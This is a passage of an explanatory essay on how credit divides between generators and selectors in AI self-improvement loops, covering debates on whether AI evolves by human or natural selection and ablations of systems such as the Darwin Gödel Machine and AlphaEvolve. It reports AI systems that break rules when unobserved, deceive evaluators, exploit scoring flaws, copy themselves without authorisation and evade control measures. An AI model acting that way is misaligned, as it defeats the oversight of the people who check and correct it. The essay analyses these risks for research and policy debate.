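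The Shapley value divides credit by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join. One assumption is that every order deserves equal weight, including orders that could never happen, such as selecting before there is anything to select from. If two contributors can achieve nothing without each other, the rule always gives them half each. A bricklayer and a mortar-mixer would split the credit for a wall equally, however skilled either was. This may be a fair way to divide their pay, but it doesn't show how much of the wall each of them caused.

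The equal weighting also limits a selector's share to half, unless the changes would do harm on average without selection, because a selector with nothing to choose from produces no gain. If stones piled at random are worth nothing as a building, Darwin's architect and the cliff each get exactly half the credit. Darwin would hardly have accepted that, and the only argument against him rests on the rule's own conditions.

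The shares also depend on what, if anything, replaces a contributor when it is removed. In the table, removing the language model left no edits. Suppose random edits replace the model's edits instead. If random edits selected by the test gain 3 points and random edits kept at random gain nothing, the selector's share rises from 42% to 54%, although the real loop is the same.

Finally, someone has to decide who counts as a contributor. If we add the company that supplies the computing, without which the loop gains nothing, the rule gives 36% to the company, 36% to the generator and 28% to the selector. The company's role is like that of the grain merchant who keeps the pigeons alive, yet it gets more credit than the selector. We could leave the company out because it didn't shape the result, but then we would be judging authorship in order to calculate the shares, when the shares were supposed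 to help us judge authorship.

### Comparisons that still make sense

We can still say that a contribution was necessary, even if we can't assign it a share of the credit. Selection adds nothing if the agents don't differ, and if edits lower scores on average, a loop without selection makes the agents worse. The generator and the selector can therefore both be necessary for the whole gain, just as a wall needs both bricks and mortar.

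We can also compare particular changes if we state what stays fixed. In the table of four loops, replacing the weak generator with the strong one adds 4 points under lenient selection and 12 under strict selection. Switching from lenient to strict selection adds 2 points with the weak generator and 10 with the strong one. The better generator therefore adds more than stricter selection, whether each is made first or second. This comparison covers only these two upgrades, and a much better test might matter more than either. The swap test supports the same kind of claim because it changes only the improver.

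METR estimated that AI assistance accounted for 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. This is a meaningful causal claim if it means that 80% of the speed-up would have disappeared without AI assistance. But it doesn't imply that people contributed only the other 20%, since the whole speed-up might also have disappeared without the engineers.

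## Whether people are still the ones selecting AI systems

People write the benchmarks for AI systems and decide which models to release, but some researchers think that competition between companies already determines these choices. Others warn that AI systems may soon evolve without anyone choosing among them.

### Competition as the selector

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. He starts from Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which he argues AI systems meet. AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs, and companies and customers spread some systems more widely than others.

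Hendrycks gives the web browser as an example of evolution outside biology. Users abandoned Internet Explorer as it grew slow and stopped working with many websites. Microsoft retired it in 2022, and the company's newer browser uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. Each user only wanted a browser that worked, much as the pointer owner in Darwin's example only wanted good dogs.

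He expects the same process to favour selfish AI systems. By "selfish" he means that a system behaves in ways that spread its own kind at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. For example, an agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The second agent will do better whenever it can gain by breaking the law unnoticed, so companies will tend to keep it.

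One objection is that the people in a company can refuse to use such an agent. Hendrycks replies in an appendix that people nominally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and writes that on this view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

A manager may prefer the law-abiding agent, but if rivals use a less scrupulous one and charge less, the manager has to switch or go out of business. The less scrupulous agent spreads either way. Hendrycks's account therefore goes further than Brandon's claim that people are part of a domestic animal's environment. The preferences of Brandon's shepherd still decide which sheep breed, whereas the manager's preferences make little difference, because competition removes managers who keep using the law-abiding agent.

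If Hendrycks is right, the case for crediting selectors as authors is weaker. A shepherd can be held responsible for the flock partly because they could choose to keep the black lambs next year. A manager who would lose too much by choosing differently has less of that freedom.

### Domesticated AI and Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich wrote their 2025 paper largely as a reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that this makes selfishness likely. In their view, Hendrycks moves between two meanings of natural selection. The first is a minimal definition that covers both dog breeding and the evolution of lions that kill their rivals' cubs, but his prediction of selfishness relies on the second, the blind selection that produced the lions. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and this has produced many meek,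 obedient breeds.

To describe the difference, Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which is like a graph where each axis measures one way a population can be more or less typical of Darwinian evolution. The axes might measure how accurately parents pass on their traits, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in those traits, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Bacteria dividing in a flask are near the corner where evolution is most typically Darwinian. Most computer viruses are further away, because they copy themselves but don't mutate.

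Boudry and Friederich place AI well away from that corner. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so AI systems lack the separate lines of descent that most animals have. Designers can also replace large parts of a system at once. Above all, intelligent people influence both which variants arise and which survive. Boudry and Friederich consider the influence on survival more important, because a selector with a purpose decisively changes what survives even if variation is random.

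A population farther from the corner isn't always safer. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics by copying genes from quite different lineages, which makes their evolution less typically Darwinian and the bacteria more dangerous. The reassuring part of Boudry and Friederich's argument therefore depends mainly on the axis for who or what does the selecting.

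They describe that axis in terms of domestication. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems fully domesticated so far, since people decide which ones to develop, approve and release.

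Calling an AI "domesticated" here means only that its traits will reflect what its selectors want, and they may want something dangerous. An army that keeps whichever drones kill most effectively is breeding domesticated drones, just as some breeders have produced vicious dogs.

Hendrycks's remaining point is that competition limits which traits people can select for. Boudry and Friederich respond with the history of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

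Aviation shows that competition can favour safety when buyers and regulators can see danger and punish it. A plane crash is hard to hide, but an agent that breaks rules only when nobody is likely to notice gives customers little to react to. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it is more opaque and has far more uses, but they don't think either difference would make selection blind.

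### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher took a position between these views in *Evolvable AI*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world of small computer programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody specified what the programs should be good at. Some became parasites that used other programs' instructions to copy themselves. The programs were far too simple to be intelligent, so selfish behaviour doesn't require an intelligent AI.

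Müller and colleagues think some current methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem, citing the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He notes that people chose the two benchmarks, a set of software bugs to fix and a set of programming exercises, that largely determine which agents reproduce. Zhang and colleagues (2025) also report in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that they kept the agents in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of a computer) and under human oversight.

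Boudry is right that people set the selection criterion in this system. But Müller and colleagues were describing a trend, and people do less in this loop than a pigeon breeder, who picks each parent and pairs it with a mate. The system can still be a case of breeding and have moved closer to an ecosystem.

### Does selecting for intelligence weaken control?

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is misleading. A cow bred to give more milk is no harder to fence in, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help a system escape control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, draws the same contrast in terms of control over reproduction.

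Boudry replies that programmers have for decades selected chess programs for playing strength. The programs now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control.

The chess example shows that a system can become much better at something without becoming harder to control. It is less reassuring about coding agents, because programming skill, unlike chess skill, helps with copying a program to another computer. Boudry could still say that being able to escape is different from having any tendency to do so. He thinks such a tendency would have to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The disagreement is therefore partly about motives, which benchmark scores don't measure.

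### Many selectors

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to *PNAS*, which had published the original paper. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry responded again in *What Does AI Want?*.

The company that develops a model may not be the only one selecting. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can copy and modify the model. Müller and colleagues argue that this looks more like ecology than farming, because users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, while a social media platform using its model selects for whatever keeps people scrolling.

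Boudry counters that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central plan, often unconsciously. He also expects people with different tastes to select AI systems for different traits, as they did with dogs, which would make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish.

This is a good reply to the claim that many selectors amount to no selector, but it works only if the selectors' preferences differ. Dog owners could keep a slow dog or a small one because nothing forced them all to want the same animal. If competition makes every company favour the cheapest agent that gets the job done, a thousand companies may select for the same traits as a single company would.

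When there are many selectors, people can also be responsible for a result that none of them intended. If millions of users each keep the chatbot they enjoy most, and chatbots become more flattering as a result, those users will have selected for flattery even though no one decided that chatbots should flatter. The owners of the Leicester flocks similarly produced two varieties without meaning to.

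### Judging an AI by its behaviour

Müller and colleagues argue that even a breeder scenario can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour. They call this "phenotypic" evaluation, after the biological term for an organism's observable traits. Such evaluation may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if an agent fails catastrophically once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of showing no such failures. If customers then give copies of the agent a million tasks, they can expect about 100 of them.

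Boudry agrees that this is a risk but says breeders have always worked this way. They chose dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

Breeders don't always get the traits they want. Boudry and Friederich (2025) mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. People controlled which of these plants reproduced, so the potatoes were domesticated in the sense that matters to Boudry and Friederich's argument. Control over reproduction therefore doesn't guarantee control over traits, and people can select an AI system without having chosen everything it does.

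The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think that deceptive AI systems could gain leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry thinks that today's language models only imitate deception, because they learned from text by people who deceive. In biology, a deceiver benefits at someone else's expense, but a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools a user. The difference is less clear during development, because if an agent can raise its score by misleading the evaluator, its number of descendants depends on whether the deception works.

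### How near the danger is

Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be dangerous and want to ban the release of self-replicating agents, but they disagree about how close such reproduction is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which language models broke into computers and made unauthorised copies. They say evolution did not produce this behaviour, but the behaviour could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

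An AI system that copies itself would evolve only if its copies survived, varied and passed on their variations. Boudry expects that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice, but he compares the likely result to the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won.

Müller and colleagues are more worried because imperfect control favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose one in a thousand self-copying programs is evasive. In each round, a clean-up tool removes 99% of the ordinary programs but only half of the evasive ones. If all survivors copy themselves at the same rate, evasive programs make up about 5% of the population after one round, 71% after two and 99% after three.

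Szathmáry's institute says that human control over AI reproduction therefore needs to be absolute, but the example supports a weaker conclusion. The evasive programs would still die out if the survivors of each round less than doubled before the next. Imperfect control can still work if every kind of program leaves fewer than one successor on average, though a program that is even harder to remove might appear before the existing ones die out.

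The original paper asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, while AI systems have only ever been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was that people had known how new diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly.

They also appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty doesn't justify delaying measures against serious harm. Boudry replies that delay can also cause harm. During the pandemic, some countries suspended a vaccine over fears of blood clots, although he says it prevented more clots than it caused. This part of the dispute is about how to act under uncertainty, not whether people are currently selecting AI systems.

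### Measurable thresholds

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but think regulators can't use it until someone makes it measurable. They propose an assessment that would ask of an AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" It would examine five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
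- whether changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code persist
- whether it has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting itself
- whether anything selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, a market or success at avoiding detection
- whether it can reach the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers

A self-improvement loop in a sandbox clearly has at least three of these properties, even if people wrote its benchmark with great care, because its changes persist, its agents vary and the benchmark selects among them. The list can therefore show that a system is able to evolve, but it does not distinguish between a benchmark and success at avoiding detection, although people control only the benchmark.

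Rana and Singh propose limits that are closer to the distinction between domesticated and feral. They would forbid AI systems to acquire computing power or deploy themselves without supervision, and would require developers to be able to revoke any variant. They also want developers of powerful agents to keep records of descent for everything from instructions to merged models. These records would help assign credit as well as improve safety, because they would show which version each change came from. But Rana and Singh don't yet specify how much of each property is too much.

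### Three degrees of human selection

Part of this dispute persists because "human selection" can mean very different amounts of human involvement. For example, a self-improvement loop might run for 80 rounds and produce 64 variants in each, or 5,120 in all.

| Degree of selection | What people do | What they leave to software |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by eye | Look at all 5,120 variants and pick a parent in each round | Producing the variants |
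| Writing a test | Write the problems and the selection rule before the loop starts | Producing, scoring and choosing |
| Deciding on budget and release | Pay for the loop, then accept or reject the final agent | Everything in between, including what counts as better |

Users of Richard Dawkins's biomorph program, from *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), choose by eye. The computer draws a parent figure and a set of slightly different offspring, and the user picks one to be the next parent. Dawkins expected tree-like shapes and was surprised to find figures that looked like insects, which he then bred from. Picbreeder, a website that researchers at the University of Central Florida launched in 2007, let the public breed pictures in the same way and continue from pictures that others had bred. One user started from a picture that looked like an alien's face and ended up with a car.

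Unlike a test that people wrote in advance, someone choosing by eye can change the goal when something unexpected appears. Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley later gave a program finished Picbreeder pictures as targets and had it select whatever looked most like them. It mostly failed to recreate them, because a picture's early ancestors often look nothing like it. For example, the car descended from an alien's face, bred by people who weren't trying to make a car.

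Choosing by eye is impractical for AI agents, so developers write tests instead. A person could look at 5,120 pictures in about seven hours, at five seconds each. If each picture were instead an agent that had solved 100 programming problems, reading every solution for one minute would take more than four working years.

At the third degree, people contribute much less information. Picking a parent in every round can convey up to 480 bits, but accepting or rejecting the final agent conveys at most one. That decision may prevent a disaster, but it can't steer the agent towards anything. Similarly, someone who lets a herd breed freely and then decides whether to sell it has power over the herd but hasn't chosen which animals breed.

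Boudry and Friederich's definition of domestication requires only the third degree, because people who control development and release control reproduction. Their prediction that AI systems will reflect what people want also requires people to set the loop's selection criterion, and that criterion has to cover the traits people care about. If software chose the criterion and people only approved the result, the AI would still be domesticated by their definition, but this would be a poor guide to its traits.

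For Hendrycks, how much people take part in selecting AI agents matters less than whether they are free to choose differently. A manager could personally examine every agent and still have to pick the one that undercuts the competition. His argument fails wherever people can reject the most competitive agent and stay in business, as strict regulation might allow.

The ecosystem scenario would occur only if people lost even the third degree and systems spread without anyone paying for or releasing them. The warning about rare failures applies much earlier, because a test can miss such failures even if people wrote every question.

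The case for crediting people with authorship of an improvement is strongest at the first and second degrees, where they decide what counts as better. At the third degree, they have causal credit for allowing the result and can be responsible for releasing it, but their role is more like that of a publisher who accepts a finished book than that of its author.

### What people still decide in AI laboratories

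Laboratories use all three degrees at once. Some of the best evidence of how they combine them comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reports that people still supply the goals but no longer need to supply the methods.

In one experiment that shows this division, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weak supervisor's performance set the lower bound, and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers set the upper one. The agents' score was the percentage of the gap they closed. If the bounds were 60 and 80 points, for example, closing 23% of the gap would give 64.6 points and closing 97% would give 79.4.

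Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, but they left almost everything else to the agents, including the design of every experiment. This is the second degree of selection. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so someone still had to judge how much weight to give the score.

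Anthropic considers the main advantage people still have to be their judgement about which problems are worth solving, which findings to believe and when an idea won't work. In breeding terms, people set the standard, check the judging and decide which lines to abandon.

Models are also improving at parts of this. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, acted as judge. It preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, however, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If wrong turns made up a tenth of all decisions, a model that scored 64% on those and 20% on the rest would be preferred to the researcher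 about 24% of the time.

Software also does some of the selection engineers used to do. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it goes in. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human review has still become a bottleneck, because Claude can write code faster than people can check it. Employees also have far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue. When variants are this easy to produce, people can judge only a smaller share of them, and their choices may matter more unless they let software choose.

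METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The estimate covers well-defined tasks, and METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speedup.

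The figure of two is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

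These differences have a large effect on how much causal credit AI assistance gets. If progress is *m* times as fast as before and AI assistance accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR tentatively estimated, the share of current progress that depends on AI assistance is:

share = 0.8 × (m − 1) ÷ m

This gives a share of 38% for METR's main estimate of 1.9 and 23% for 1.4. Over the full range from 1.1 to 2.9, the share runs from 7% to 52%, without accounting for METR's uncertainty about the 80%.

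Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where someone has already decided what counts as success. It is therefore more useful for judging how fast AI can help meet a standard than for judging who sets one. Lorica notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to messier work.

People at Anthropic also keep the third degree of selection, including the rules for when faster progress calls for more caution. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that one of the company's thresholds requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's research work to be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

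METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) raises a similar doubt about Anthropic's models from July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to settle such disagreements. The company said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, so competition limited what the public could learn about a decision that people still make.

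## How much of the gain comes from proposing and how much from choosing

In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a self-improvement loop, run the loop again and see how much worse it does. A similar test for pear growing would mean rerunning two thousand years of it with the gardeners keeping seedlings at random, which nobody can do.

In some loops, informed proposals achieve almost nothing unless something selects among them. In others, building on selected results adds only a few per cent to what a language model finds through repeated attempts from scratch. None of the experiments described here compares informed edits with random ones both with and without selection, so we can only partly tell how much of the gain comes from each.

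### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine was a theoretical design for an AI that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They started with one coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The model's weights were frozen, so every improvement had to come from the harness. The starting harness had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

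Each cycle begins by drawing a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for some agents than for others. An agent's chance is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

Here *a* is the share of test problems the agent solves, and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the problems and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are almost equally likely to be chosen. The rule makes an agent less likely to be chosen as it gains working children, whereas a pigeon breeder would keep breeding from a champion.

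Next, another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a problem that the parent failed to solve. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer. The parent then makes the change in a copy of its own code. One change in the winning lineage made the agent check whether its solution had altered anything besides test files, and try again if it hadn't.

The child agent is tested in stages because testing is expensive. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects, it first tries 10 problems. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it tries another 140. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, only agents that solve more than 40% of the first 10 problems take the longer test.

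Any child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, however low its score. Only about half of the children in the SWE-bench run qualified. The loop uses the scores later, when it draws parents.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench problems, up from 20%. Its score rose from 14% to 38% on the Polyglot problems used in the loop, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, so nearly a third of the gain didn't carry over. The evolved SWE-bench harness also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of the problems with the original harness and 59.5% with the evolved one.

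People had fixed a good deal before the first cycle:

- the language models
- the starting agent and its two tools
- the benchmarks and the thresholds for each stage of testing
- the rules for drawing parents and for entering the archive, which the agents could not change
- the instructions to the diagnosing model, which asked for improvements that would help with any project
- the number of cycles, the time limits and the sandbox

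People had some influence over the proposals, through the instructions, as well as over the selection. The instructions also included the official tests for the problem that the parent agent had failed, which the diagnosing model could read. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised particular tests.

### Removing self-modification or the archive

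Zhang and colleagues ran three altered versions of the loop.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full loop | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest-scoring agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without self-modification removes only the benefit of letting improved agents make the later changes, which was 11 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. A language model still writes informed edits in that version, so the comparison doesn't measure everything the generator contributes.

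The version without an archive comes closer to removing selection, because scores no longer affect which agent becomes the next parent. In this version, the same model, reading the same kind of failure records, gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. This is good evidence that selection contributed to the gain, but it doesn't isolate the effect of selection. A loop with a single line of descent also can't go back to an earlier agent after a bad edit, so its later edits all start from damaged code.

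The archive helped in two ways. Always picking the highest scorer did about 16 points better on both benchmarks than always using the latest agent. Sometimes picking weaker agents as well added another 8 to 10 points. The line leading to the best SWE-bench agent includes two agents, from cycles 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents and that a strict breeder would have culled.

The losses from the ablations don't show what share of the gain each part produced. On SWE-bench, removing self-modification lowered the score by 11 points and removing the archive lowered it by 27. Together that is 38 points, more than the total gain of 30. As with the Price equation, some points depend on both parts, so they are counted twice.

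Some of the differences are also too small to interpret. The Polyglot scores come from 50 problems, so 28% and 30% differ by a single problem. Three runs of the full loop on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests its lead is real. But the comparisons are not at equal cost, since a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000.

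### AlphaEvolve

In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, a person defines "What?" and the system works out "How?" (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any new version. Google's Gemini models then propose edits after seeing earlier programs and their scores.

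AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

The team ran ablations on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. They removed either evolution or the background information in the prompt, and for matrix multiplication they also tried using only a small language model. Each change made the results clearly worse, averaged over three runs.

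The "no evolution" ablation gives the model the same starting program every time. This removes what Darwin called adding up, but the system can still keep the best of its attempts. In the fantail example, this would be like waiting for a single chick to hatch with all sixteen extra feathers. For a language model the wait is much shorter, because it can make many useful changes at once.

Novikov and colleagues also compare AlphaEvolve with its predecessor, FunSearch, which used smaller models and needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. With 1,000 times fewer attempts, selection supplies about 10 fewer bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The larger language models don't supply all of those bits, since AlphaEvolve also gives its models more background and lets them edit whole files.

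None of these ablations removed the work people did before the system started. The mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and advised on how to formulate them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding hidden constraints and working out which scoring would lead it to valid solutions.

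### Evolution against repeated sampling

If a language model's proposals are good enough, people may not need a loop. They could ask the model for thousands of independent solutions and keep the best, which is called repeated sampling. This still involves selection, but only once, and choosing the best of 8,000 programs conveys at most 13 bits of information, however good the winner is.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared repeated sampling with ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system, on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 per method on each. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. They also tried showing the model a random set of its earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, and this did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on six. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem,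 so the exact counts may be partly luck.

How people set up a problem mattered more than the search method. On one of the nine problems, which involves an inequality from Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the study had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, a further drop about twenty times as large as the first. Breeders have no closely equivalent way to change what can vary.

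Evolutionary search is hard to compare fairly with repeated sampling because an evolutionary loop has to show the model earlier programs, which makes its prompts much longer. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that one proposal in such a loop used about six times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as one independent attempt. They compared three evolutionary methods with repeated sampling on five tasks, giving both sides the same number of tokens and disqualifying programs that had exploited flaws in the scoring.

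Evolution's advantage over sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons, including one in which sampling did slightly better. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, the advantage was 23% to 28%. The goal in that problem is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. These margins may be too low, because the evolutionary runs were still improving when the comparison had to stop.

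Oved and colleagues say the Heilbronn problem is an exception because it can be improved over many steps, so editing a good program keeps producing gains. Darwin's cases differ in a similar way, since fantail pigeons needed many small steps and ancon sheep apparently only one. When a language model can produce a nearly finished solution in one attempt, many tasks that would have needed many steps need only about one.

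Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested a very simple form of cumulative selection. They kept only the best program found so far and asked the model for hundreds of edits to it in each round. With the same number of model responses, this beat repeated sampling on packing circles into a square and set a record among published methods. On another problem, about sums and differences of sets of numbers, the two methods did equally well.

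Their method is much like the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always picked the highest scorer, which did worse than the full loop. One possible reason is that an agent's score on 60 problems depends partly on luck, whereas a computer can measure a packing of circles exactly. Always breeding from the top scorer is riskier when it may only have been lucky.

Selection can also influence a loop by determining which examples the generator sees. In *DeltaEvolve*, Jiang, Ding and Zhu (2026) ran an AlphaEvolve-style system on five tasks and varied which earlier programs the model saw. When they replaced the best programs with random ones, scores fell by 9% to 46%. Hiding the numerical scores while still showing the best programs made little difference.

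This seems to conflict with the success of random examples in Gideoni and colleagues' study. The two teams used different tasks, models and ways of sampling, and such differences can reverse a ranking. In an earlier paper, *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found a task on which the method that looked worst after one run was the best after forty.

### Changing one side at a time

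Newer systems try to improve either the choosing or the proposing. *DarwinX*, from Salesforce, concentrates on choosing. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe its selection rule as their contribution and say they mean "natural selection" literally. The loop changes only the harness and leaves the language model frozen, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

A child agent must gain more than it loses relative to its parent, and its total losses must stay below a set limit. Suppose each agent tries every task five times and the limit is 0.3 of a task. One child solves a new task every time (+1.0) but fails once in five on a task its parent always solved (−0.2). It passes, with a net gain of 0.8. Another child solves two new tasks every time (+2.0) but always fails one old task and fails another once in five (−1.2). Its net gain is also 0.8, but the rule rejects it because its losses exceed the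 limit. The loop can later merge agents that are good at different tasks.

This system raised a frozen model's score from 43.5% to 93.0% on WebArena-Infinity, which tests tasks on websites, and by 7.7 points to 83.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. The Salesforce team uses "natural selection" to mean that nobody picks winners by hand or supplies model answers. But people chose the benchmarks and wrote the selection rule, so this is artificial selection in which software applies a human standard. A language model also helps to choose, as a verifier that reads the evidence and can reject a child.

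These gains don't show how much the selection rule contributed, because the loop also gave its generator rich information, including successful attempts by other solvers. The DarwinX ablation tests which evolved skills account for the improvement, but crediting the selection rule would require knowing what the same edits would have achieved under an ordinary rule.

*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner test of proposing. It compares two loops with the same models, starting agent and way of choosing parents. The comparison loop wrote its edits using records from the chosen parents. The paper's own loop also used a summary of how all the earlier agents had done on the same problem, including agents that would never be parents.

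For example, 10 of 17 attempts at one bug had ended with no changes submitted. The summary pointed to the code that decides when an attempt is over, and the next agent checked that it had a solution before it stopped. With summaries like this, the best agent solved 72.1% of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 68.9% in the other loop, and 96.7% of the Polyglot problems, compared with 90.8%. The weakest run with summaries beat the strongest run of the other loop on both benchmarks.

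The Mendel Gödel Machine also improves how agents write their changes. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares it with the earlier Huxley–Gödel Machine, starting both from the same agent and allowing each 200 evaluations. The starting agent scored 50.8% on Polyglot. The Huxley–Gödel Machine raised that score to 77.9%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 93.2%.

Both results support the view that the source of the variants matters. But Yan and colleagues improved the proposals by giving the generator more test results, so some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the tests.

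Informed edits can still introduce faults that a model doesn't detect. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a loop that accepts any new version that runs, without comparing scores. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol added a feature that shortened the record of long tasks. On a set of banking tasks, the feature deleted the customers' requests, and the agent's first score was lower than the starting agent's.

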